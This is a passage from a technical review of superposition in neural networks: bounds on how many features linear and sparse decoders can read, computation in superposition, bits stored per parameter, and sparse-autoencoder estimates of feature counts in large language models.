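| Linear map, sufficient: $k^2\ln m$ | 1,400 | 138,000 |

With the constants included and ε = 0.5, the construction above needs about 22,000 dimensions for k = 10, not 1,400. For k = 100 it needs 2.2 million, which is pointless because a million would be enough to give each feature its own.

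Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare 920 and 20,000 with a typical transformer width of 4,096, and conclude that such a layer is wide enough for sparse search but far too narrow for linear reading. The theorem behind the 20,000 does not cover this case. It requires ε to exceed $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$, which is 2.24 here, while even a decoder that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 1.

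Their conclusion about linear reading is still right, as a simpler argument shows. Suppose each reading returns its own feature at full strength. By the minimum from the previous section, the squared interference over all readings totals at least m²/d − m, so some reading has at least m/d − 1. If the k largest interfering terms in that reading sum to less than ε in absolute value, each of the rest is below ε/k, and all their squares together come to less than ε² + mε²/k². It follows that

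$$d > \frac{m}{1 + \varepsilon^2 + m\varepsilon^2/k^2}$$

For a million features and ε = 0.5, this bound is about 38,000 dimensions when k = 100 and 400 when k = 10. It never exceeds k²/ε², however many features there are, so we need the longer proof to show that the width must also grow with the logarithm of m.

Linear reading still allows a great deal of superposition. If k and ε stay fixed, the number of linearly readable features grows exponentially with the width, just as the number of nearly orthogonal directions does. But linear reading severely limits how many features can be active together. In a layer of width 4,096 with a million features, the formulas with constants set to one allow about 17 active features for the linear construction and about 545 for sparse search.

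### Two vectors for each feature

Garg and colleagues call $a_i$ the representation vector of feature i and $b_i$ its probe vector. As in the earlier example with "cat" and "happy", only the overlaps between one feature's probe vector and another's representation vector must be small. Two representation vectors, or two probe vectors, may overlap heavily.

They prove that the two kinds of vector can be arranged very strangely. A simplified version of their construction starts with nearly orthogonal directions $c_i$ and adds two coordinates to the layer:

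$$a_i = (c_i,\,3,\,0), \qquad b_i = (c_i,\,0,\,3)$$

The inner product of $b_i$ with $a_j$ equals that of $c_i$ with $c_j$, so every reading is as accurate as before. But any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probe vectors, while a feature's representation vector and probe vector have a cosine of only 0.1. Someone who measured the angles between feature directions in this layer would wrongly think it was too crowded for its features to be read accurately.

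This arrangement depends on long vectors, here of length 3.2. Garg and colleagues show that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and ε is small, each feature's representation and probe vectors must be nearly equal, and the vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

The difference between the two vectors matters because researchers use directions both to read features and to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A probe vector that detects a feature perfectly can be the wrong one to add to switch that feature on, because it can also change the readings for other features. In the cat example, adding the representation vector (1, 0) raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the probe vector (1, −0.75) raises "cat" by 1.56 and lowers "happy" by 0.94.

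### Adding a bias and an activation function

Each unit in the next layer of a network adds a bias to its weighted sum and applies an activation function such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that this doesn't substantially reduce the width needed compared with a linear map. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and a unit's output is positive exactly when its feature is present. An increasing activation function never reverses the order of two inputs, so the weighted sum must already be larger for every input with the feature than for every input without it. A threshold on that sum would therefore detect the feature equally well, and the argument from interfering pairs again gives a lower bound of the same order.

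This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, in which a ReLU made two features readable that no linear decoder could read well. In that example, the ReLU reduced the average error, and the input with both features active added little to the average because it was rare. The strict guarantee covers every input, however rare, so the error on that one input counts as a failure.

The lower bound covers a single layer of units with increasing activation functions. Garg and colleagues leave open the capacity of more powerful decoders, such as two-layer networks. Basis pursuit and similar searches work by repeated correction, and a network could spread the corrections over several layers. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can carry out this kind of iterative sparse recovery. The proof does not show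 whether language models learn to do it with their own features.

### Most inputs instead of every input

The quadratic cost comes from demanding success on the worst combination of active features. Vompa asks instead for a small error with high probability. Fix any set of k active features, draw all the feature directions at random, and let the values be anything between −1 and 1 that does not depend on the directions. Without noise, reading each feature along its own direction gives errors below ε for all m features at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

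$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The width is now proportional to k. The interference in a reading is a sum of up to k terms. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and the sum's typical size is at most about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the total is proportional to k.

With a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 1,500 dimensions for k = 10 and 15,300 for k = 100. For k = 100, the strict guarantee requires 38,000 dimensions at the same tolerance, more than twice as many. The two results are consistent because, at 15,300 dimensions, some combinations of 100 features must cause errors above ε, but any particular combination is unlikely to do so when the directions are drawn at random.

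Vompa checked the theory in many settings, with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once, running 40,000 simulated trials for each. As failures became rarer, their rates approached those given by a Gaussian approximation of the interference. In another simulation, with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, Vompa adjusted how strongly each active feature was written into the activation vector to compensate in advance for interference between them. This made it easier for a linear reading to separate active features from inactive ones. Earlier layers of a network could in principle make the same adjustment, but the activation vector would then no longer be a sum weighted by the true feature values.

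This more generous bound assumes that directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, and whether it applies to language models depends mainly on that assumption. Training makes the assumption doubtful. In the experiments on word co-occurrence described earlier, words that often appeared together received overlapping directions, so the interference between commonly active features did not have random signs. Some of that overlap helps decoding, but the benefit could disappear for an unusual combination of features. Vompa acknowledges that the connection to language models is speculative. The strict guarantee is probably too pessimistic for ordinary text, but there is no good reason to assume that trained directions behave like random ones.

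### What a failed linear probe shows

Suppose a layer of width 4,096 stores a million features along random directions. Each feature has value 1 on one input in ten thousand and is absent otherwise, so about 100 are active at a time. The interference in a reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$. If a researcher tests a linear probe for one feature on equal numbers of inputs with and without that feature, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time.

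On ordinary inputs, the same probe would score poorly by other measures. The feature's variance is only 0.0001, while the variance of the interference is 0.024, so the reading explains about 0.4% of the feature's variance. No linear decoder can do better on average over the million features, because their shares of explained variance sum to at most 4,096. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe would also produce about seven false alarms for every true detection. A study would therefore count almost all of these features if it required 95% accuracy on balanced examples, but none if it required an R² of 0.9.

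A probe can also do well in testing and then fail on new combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated synthetic activations from known features and trained linear probes to detect whether one feature's value was above 0.5. They then tested on combinations of active features that they had left out of the training data. With up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83% accurate on these new combinations. A sparse search that first learned the feature directions from data reached 92%. Given the true directions, the search was about 97% accurate with up to 10,000 features. So most of the information that the linear probes missed was present in the activations.

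The probes' failure may be partly due to the training data rather than the limits of linear decoding. If the first feature always occurs with the second during training, a probe can learn to rely on the second. Sparse search using learned directions did worse than linear probes when there were many features, because it could no longer learn the directions accurately. Someone studying a real network faces the same difficulty because they don't have the true directions.

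On real language models, the advantage almost disappeared. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Average accuracy was 95.8% for classifiers that used the output of sparse search and 95.6% for linear probes on the raw activations. For the much smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4% and 92.2%. These tests did not hold out combinations of concepts, so they could not reveal the failure seen in the synthetic data. The results give little reason to think linear probes miss many of the properties researchers usually test for, but they can't rule out other features that only nonlinear methods can read.

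Using powerful nonlinear probes instead of linear ones would make the count too high. A nonlinear probe that can recover "cat" and "happy" can also compute "either a cat or a happy text, but not both", even if the network never represents that property separately. Its success shows that the information is in the activation vector, but counting everything it can compute would include any function of the stored features. A linear probe's failure shows only that this probe did not recover the property to the required accuracy on the inputs used. Before concluding that the feature is absent, a researcher would have to rule out interference and check whether a nonlinear probe can find it.

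## How many features can be computed, and how many bits are stored

A decoder recovers values that an earlier layer has already written into the activation vector, but a network must also compute new features from old ones, such as "a legal document about horses" from "mentions a horse" and "is a legal document". The weights must encode which old features each new one depends on. Because a layer has a limited number of weights, this requirement limits the number of computed features far more tightly than the packing of directions does. The activation vector can also carry only a limited amount of information about an input, but that limit is very loose.

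### The cost of specifying what to compute

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature, an early example of computation with shared neurons. Computing one absolute value separately takes two ReLUs, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had fewer neurons than features, but it could still do this on sparse inputs by sharing neurons among features. Shi and colleagues describe one trick it learned. When a feature raised an unrelated output, another neuron lowered that output, and the output's own ReLU set any negative result to zero.

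How far can such sharing go? Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study tasks with m outputs, where each output is the AND of two input features, meaning that it is active exactly when both inputs are. A list that assigns a pair of inputs to each output defines one task, and all such lists together form a family. One architecture has to serve the whole family, with only its parameters changing from task to task. The limit follows from counting:

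1. Two different tasks require different answers on at least one input, so they cannot use the same parameter values.
2. A family of T tasks therefore needs at least T different parameter settings. Describing one of them takes about $\log_2 T$ bits for nearly every task, since there are too few short descriptions to go round.
3. Reordering m distinct outputs already gives m! tasks, and $\log_2 m!$ is about $m\log_2(m/e)$. The parameters therefore need order m log m bits.
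4. A fixed number of d × d weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per parameter, holds order d² bits.

It follows that the number of computed features is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\log d}$$

For a million outputs, step 3 gives about 18.5 million bits. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the number of features it can compute in this sense, but squares the number of nearly orthogonal directions that random packing guarantees at a fixed overlap.

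The argument does not depend on the activation function or on how the network arranges its features. It also holds when the network makes some errors. Adler and Shavit choose tasks that disagree on many inputs, so that one network cannot count as computing two of them, even if it is allowed to be wrong on a fixed fraction (below one half) of inputs. Shi and colleagues add that this fraction refers to inputs that activate one of the listed pairs. If the list is short compared with the number of possible pairs, a network that always outputs "no" would be right on most pairs of active inputs without computing anything.

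The logarithm arises because the outputs must appear in a specified order. If they can appear in any order, and the list contains at most half of all possible pairs, Adler and Shavit's guarantee when errors are allowed falls to order m bits, which would still limit m to order d².

This limit applies to families of tasks, and a single specialised function can need far fewer bits. For example, a million features can be ordered in million-factorial ways, but one sentence is enough to specify the ordering that leaves them unchanged or the one that reverses them. Whether the limit matters for a language model therefore depends on how arbitrary its computations are. Birthdays of historical figures are close to arbitrary, while the plurals of English nouns mostly follow a rule. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes.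 That seems too strong, because the proof gives only an upper limit, and only for arbitrary tasks.

They also construct networks that come close to the limit. In the simplest version, each output has a random group of neurons that receive both of that output's inputs. Each neuron adds the inputs it receives, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only if both inputs are active. Averaging over the group reduces the noise from other outputs whose groups overlap with it. Inputs that feed many outputs need a different arrangement, but the full construction computes any list of m ANDs exactly with a width of order $\sqrt m\log m$, and such layers can be stacked without accumulating errors.

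However, the construction assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by order $k2^k\log m$, which is more than $10^{32}$ for k = 100. The construction shows that the limit is nearly tight for very sparse inputs, but a layer with a hundred active features is unlikely to work this way.

### Every pair at once

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a layer that seems to break Adler and Shavit's limit. It takes m input features and makes the AND of every possible pair readable, which is m(m − 1)/2 new features. It works as follows:

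1. Connect each neuron, with weight 1, to a small random subset of the inputs.
2. Give every neuron an offset of −1 and a ReLU. A neuron then outputs 0 if none or one of its inputs is active, 1 if two are active, and 2 if three are.
3. To read the AND of two inputs, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with a probability of 5%. Any two inputs then share about 25 neurons. If inputs a, b and c are active, the reading for "a and b" averages 1.05, where the extra 0.05 comes from neurons that also connect to c. The reading for a and an inactive input averages 0.1, and the reading for two inactive inputs averages less than 0.01. A threshold of one half will nearly always give the right answer, so 10,000 neurons can handle all 499,500 pairs, which would need 499,500 neurons if each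 pair had its own.

For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the width that Hänni and colleagues need grows only as a power of $\log m$. The guarantee is still impractical. Shi and colleagues point out that one version of the bound includes a factor of $(\log_2 m)^8$, which is about 25 billion when $m$ is a million. This version also assumes that each input has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, the width grows as $\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors.

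Adler and Shavit's limit would require a width of at least order m for about m²/2 outputs, which is much more than $\sqrt m$. The results are still consistent, because computing the AND of every pair in a standard order is a single task for a given m, so specifying it takes no bits. The neurons' random connections don't encode which ANDs matter. A later layer selects the ANDs it needs, and the weights that make an arbitrary selection must contain the bits that Adler and Shavit count.

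The small errors that Hänni and colleagues allow do not seem to explain the difference. Shi and colleagues note that a reading that is always within one half of the correct value becomes exact once it passes through a threshold.

Small errors can grow when one layer feeds another, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that reduce the errors in the activation vector. They state that a deep network of width $d$ can then emulate logical circuits with roughly $d^{1.5}$ gates per layer, again up to logarithmic factors. This is fewer than $d^2/\log d$ for large widths, so here the two figures do not even appear to conflict.

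### Readable ANDs in random networks

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no training makes all pairwise ANDs readable. To see why, consider a simplified layer in which every weight is +1 or −1 at random, and only two inputs can ever be active. For some neurons, the two inputs have weights of the same sign, and for the others they have opposite signs. The average outputs after the ReLU are:

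| Active inputs | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference between the two averages is exactly the AND. A linear decoder can compute this difference by giving positive weights to the same-sign neurons and negative weights to the others. The theorem covers normally distributed weights and more active inputs, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$.

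A million input features form about 500 billion pairs. If researchers counted every AND of a pair that a linear probe could read, they would count about 500 billion in a sufficiently wide random layer, even though training had selected none of them and no later layer used them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Samuel Marks's earlier finding that probes can read arbitrary XORs (one or the other, but not both) of concepts from language models. They also advise caution about features that sparse autoencoders find.

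A successful probe for a combined feature is weak evidence that the network uses the combination. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control, but even a feature that is readable only after training might play no part in the output. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to change that feature and observe what happens downstream.

### The dispute over compressed computation

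These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network in which training seemed to have found such weights. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features, most of them zero on any given input. It first represented each feature along a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direct path around the neurons then carried the features to the output, which supplied the x in the target.

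An obvious way to handle 100 features with 50 neurons is to give one neuron to each of 50 features and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this, so it appeared to compute more than 50 ReLUs. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" to avoid confusing the two.

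Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the direct path. The random directions overlap slightly, so what arrives at each output is x plus small amounts of the other features. To reach the overall target, the neurons have to produce

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where x is now the list of all 100 values, and the matrix M corrects for the overlaps. In 1,000 dimensions these are typically about 0.03.

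Bhagat and colleagues trained the neurons on this target directly, which allowed them to change M. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. That solution's loss is 1/12 per active feature, because it ignores half of the features and each ignored feature adds 1/6 on average when active. They also took a network that had trained with M and continued its training without M. Its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution, so M had done more than help training find a good way to compute the ReLUs. Replacing M with a random matrix gave a similar advantage, which grew with the size of the matrix's entries up to about 0.03.

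Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs, and Bhagat and colleagues don't fully explain how the network exploits M. Still, if the advantage disappears when the network has only the 100 ReLUs to compute, it can hardly have come from computing them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the 50 neurons and 100 features but removed the direct path and changed the loss. (Heimersheim also co-wrote both earlier papers.) With squared error, the network again learned half of the features and ignored the rest, but with the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Squared error penalizes one error of 1 as much as 100 errors of 0.1, while the fourth power penalizes it as much as 10,000 of them, so ignoring a feature adds far more to the loss relative to small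 errors. The researchers tried several exponents from 2.5 to 8, and all had this effect.

The network's solution resembles the constructions of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which serves as its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10–12 codewords. The output weights approximately invert the input weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the strongest output then belonged to the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from its list of codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for the solution that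 ignores half of the features. Codewords that the researchers designed worked about equally well, so the exact choice seems to matter little.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a small network with a suitable loss. The computation is only approximate. Even when a single feature is active, the output has a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because scaling down the outputs reduces interference on inactive features. The network also computes only two functions per neuron. A network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error fairly evenly, but the researchers did not check whether it used the same kind of code. Language models train on a different loss and compute far more varied functions, so the result is weak evidence about how many features they compute per neuron.

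### Bits in an activation vector

If coordinates could have unlimited precision, a single one could encode any amount of text in its decimal places. Real activations have finite precision and some noise. Suppose each coordinate lies between −R and R, and that two values must differ by at least δ for the rest of the network to tell them apart. At most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values fit in this range. With d coordinates there are at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^d$ combinations, so the vector carries no more than

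$$d\log_2\left(1 + \frac{2R}{\delta}\right)$$

bits. If a layer has 4,096 coordinates with 16 distinguishable values each, which is 4 bits per coordinate, the limit is 16,384 bits.

Now suppose that the vector has to name which 100 of a million features are active. The number of possible sets is the binomial coefficient "a million choose 100", and so naming one of them takes

$$\log_2\binom{10^6}{100} \approx 1{,}470 \text{ bits}$$

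This is 9% of the limit. Giving each active feature one of 16 strengths adds 400 bits. In practice the number would be lower, since some features are much more common than others and many tend to occur together.

Information capacity alone would allow far more features than can be decoded in practice. With exactly 100 features active at a time, 16,384 bits could distinguish sets drawn from about $10^{51}$ features. With a million features, about 1,500 could be active at once. But even sparse search needs about 1,840 dimensions to decode 100 active features out of a million, which is more than one dimension for every bit it recovers about which features are active. A fixed linear map that has to work on every input needs far more.

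### Bits in the weights

An activation vector describes one input, while the weights hold everything the network has learned. Adler and Shavit assume that each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. Two groups have tried to measure that number by training language models on data with known information content.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each person's randomly chosen details, including birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, take about 48 bits, not counting the name. The researchers used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. GPT-2-style models reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, one person's details take up the equivalent of about 24 parameters.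 After suitable training, models could also answer questions about these facts, so they had learned more than a fixed sequence of words.

Reducing the weights to 8 bits each did not lower this capacity, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, capacity depended mostly on the total number of parameters. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters on each token but stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size. Junk training data had a larger effect. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored one twentieth as much useful information.

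In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how many bits the trained model saved when compressing its training data, and increased the amount of data until the savings stopped growing. The maximum was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across 16 small models of different shapes, the average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 0.32 bits per parameter.

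*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts are secret. It treats 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier figure of 2 and works with a range of 2–4 bits. The two figures may be better understood as different measurements, since the 2 is for facts that a model can learn from varied sentences and the 3.6 is for exact strings. Both come from experiments on artificial data, and neither is the number of bits that a language model devotes to computing its features.

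With that caveat, the measured rates indicate the rough scale of Adler and Shavit's limit. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million parameters. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it holds 34 to 60 million bits, enough to specify an arbitrary ordering of about 1.7 to 3 million outputs. A transformer layer contains several such matrices, and features that follow rules take fewer bits to specify, so this is not an estimate of how many features a real layer computes.

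### Why bits and directions give different counts

In a version of the earlier animal example, each text is about one of 1,024 animals. One layer gives each animal its own direction, and a second layer represents each animal as a different combination of ten yes-or-no attributes. Both layers carry 10 bits about the animal, because $\log_2 1024 = 10$, but the first uses 1,024 directions and the second uses 10. A linear probe with a threshold could pick out any single animal in either layer, so probing for animals would not reveal this difference.

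The number of bits depends only on how many cases the activation vectors distinguish and how often each occurs. It stays the same under any one-to-one change of format, even one that scrambles the vectors so that no feature is linearly readable. The number of directions depends on which properties have their own direction and which the layer builds by combining others. A researcher who knows that a layer carries 10 bits about animals therefore doesn't know whether to look for 1,024 directions or 10.

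## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

The limits worked out so far don't show how many features a trained network holds, and linear probes can find only properties that a researcher has already named. Most estimates come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large set of directions from unlabelled activation vectors. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, even though simpler methods often do better at detecting known ones. Counting the directions an SAE learns gives an estimate of the number of features, but the result depends heavily on choices the researcher makes before training.

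### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder in the 2022 toy model squeezed features into a narrower layer. An SAE does the opposite. It expands an activation vector h of length d into a longer list of N values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. Each of the N units is a latent. Latent i has a direction $v_i$ and a value $\hat z_i$, which are estimates of a feature's direction and value:

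$$\hat z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i, h\rangle + c_i), \qquad \hat h = v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat z_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ and offset $c_i$ determine when the latent is active, and $v_0$ is a constant. An SAE computes each latent's value with one linear map and a ReLU, so it can miss features that a more elaborate search could recover.

Without further constraints, an SAE with N larger than d could rebuild every vector perfectly using latents that mean nothing. Training therefore has to favour sparse lists. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with an L1 penalty, a charge on the sum of the latents' values:

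$$|h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \hat z_i\,|v_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how strongly activity is penalized. The factor $|v_i|$, the length of the latent's direction, prevents training from lowering the penalty just by making the values smaller and the directions longer.

The L1 penalty also distorts the values. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length s to h, and a single latent points in exactly the right direction. If the latent contributes a length x, the loss is $(s-x)^2 + \lambda x$, which is smallest at

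$$x = s - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The SAE underestimates the feature by λ/2. If s is below λ/2, the loss is lowest when the latent is zero, so a strong penalty can remove weak features from the count.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a different method, TopK, which keeps the k largest latent values on each input, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. This avoids the shrinkage and lets the researcher directly choose L0, the average number of active latents per input. In their tests, TopK gave lower reconstruction error than L1 training at the same L0. Its drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is.

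### From activations to a list of latents

To turn an SAE into a feature count, researchers go through roughly these steps:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation vectors at one layer.
2. Choose N and either λ or k, then train the SAE on those vectors.
3. Run the trained SAE on more text and discard dead latents, which never become active. Both Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive on 10 million tokens.
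4. Show a language model some texts that strongly activate a latent and some that don't, and ask it for a description of the difference.
5. Have a language model label new texts using that description, and check how well the labels match the latent's actual values.

The live count is the number of latents left after step 3. Researchers usually apply the last two steps to a sample and can use it to estimate how many latents have a good description.

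Step 3 is biased against rare features. If a latent activates on one token in 100 million, independently of its past activity, it has a 90% chance of never activating during a 10-million-token test and being counted as dead.

The descriptions can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well on a common test, because the test gave too little weight to false alarms. Templeton and colleagues examined four latents closely and found that when one was strongly active, its concept was nearly always present. They found it much harder to measure whether a latent was active whenever its concept was present.

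Even a good score doesn't show that a latent matches a feature of the network. Shi and colleagues' survey cites an experiment with SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A count of latents with good descriptions is therefore not evidence about what the network learned until it has been compared with the count from similarly constrained SAEs.

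### The dictionary size is a choice

The researcher chooses how many latents an SAE has. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares the sizes different groups chose, relative to the width of the layer. The commenter's own team mostly used twice the width, and Anthropic's earlier work concentrated on eight times. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized Anthropic model that Templeton and colleagues studied, the commenter estimated ratios from 83 to 2,833. Those figures assume a width of about 12,000, since Anthropic has not published the real one. Another guess on the same page, about 8,200, would raise the largest ratio to about 4,000.

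Neither reconstruction nor sparsity guarantees that training will leave surplus latents unused, so the number of live latents can exceed the true number of features. Suppose a network has only two features, with directions of length 1 at right angles, and that both are often active together with value 1. Two latents can reconstruct such an input exactly at an L1 penalty of 2λ. A third latent, pointing halfway between them, can reconstruct it alone at a penalty of only $\sqrt2\lambda$. Training can therefore lower the loss on these inputs by using the third latent, even though the network has no third feature.

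TopK has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector with one active latent by having latents in every direction. In a layer of width two, 100 evenly spaced directions would keep the squared error below 0.1% of each vector's squared length, even if the vectors were pure noise.

### Dictionaries with millions of latents

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from SAEs with far larger dictionaries than earlier ones. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues trained one on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4.

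| Model | N | Dead latents | Live latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary was half the size of the largest Claude dictionary but had more live latents. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 had more features, because the dictionaries were trained differently. Gao and colleagues kept more latents alive by initializing each latent's encoder weights to its direction and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to model the remaining error. Without such measures, up to 90% of their latents died.

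All three Claude dictionaries had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which left up to 35% out of the reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructed ones, the model's loss rose to the level expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing a whole layer increases the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

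### Missing London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their largest dictionary was by searching it for concepts that the model could clearly recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To search for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five latents most active on its last token. Claude then wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. A latent described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists did not count as a latent for Richard Feynman, but one whose description added "especially Richard Feynman" barely qualified.

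Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model probably contains many more features than they found. Their search could have missed some latents, for example if a borough's latent was only the sixth most active, but this is unlikely to explain why they found none for 40% of the boroughs.

Their conclusion also assumes that the model has a separate feature for each borough. They note that a dictionary could identify New York City by combining latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". The network might represent boroughs in a similar way, and a larger dictionary might then add borough latents without revealing any new basic parts. The check is good evidence that the dictionary is missing concepts the model represents, but weaker evidence that it is missing separate directions.

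### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

The missing concepts were mostly the rare ones. Templeton and colleagues took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In all three, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below

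$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

For the largest dictionary, with 12 million live latents, this frequency is a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided when rescaled by the number of live latents. If this pattern holds, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should take around a billion live latents.

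To estimate the total number of features from this rule, we also need to know how rare the model's rarest features are. Suppose a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens. If it learns a feature for every concept that appears at least 1,000 times in the training data, its rarest features occur once in 10 billion tokens, and a complete dictionary needs about 10 billion live latents. If a concept has to appear 100,000 times, the dictionary needs about 100 million. The SAE results don't determine which threshold is right.

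The rule comes from concepts with unambiguous one-word names, and it may not hold for sarcasm or errors in code. Counting names is also imprecise, since a search for the element "lead" finds the verb as well. Because the SAEs' training text was very similar to the model's own, the experiment can't show whether rare concepts lack latents because the model represents them poorly or because the SAE saw too few examples.

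Testing the extrapolation would take a lot of compute. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents, $N$, times the number of training steps. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the number of steps also grows in proportion to $N$, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for SAEs trained on GPT-4 to converge grew more slowly, as about $N^{0.65}$, but noted that this can't continue forever because each latent would eventually get almost no training. The test for dead latents would also need a much larger sample, since 10 million tokens would almost never include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

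### Extrapolating the reconstruction error

Another approach is to measure how the error falls as N grows and look for the size at which extra latents stop helping. Gao and colleagues fitted the following law to TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, where an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation vector:

$$L(N,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,N^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

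With 128 active latents, this becomes approximately

$$L = 2.14\,N^{-0.22} + 0.18$$

The predicted error is 28% with a million latents, 23% with 16 million and 20% with a billion. It never falls below 18%. Halving the portion above 18% requires about 23 times as many latents.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders (2024)* reports a similar pattern for vectors that represent whole abstracts of scientific papers. The error fell as a power of N, with an exponent that rose from 0.12 to 0.18 as k increased from 16 to 64. Over the same range of k, the GPT-4 formula gives exponents of 0.13 to 0.19. Such similar exponents on such different data suggest that the slow improvement is not limited to one model.

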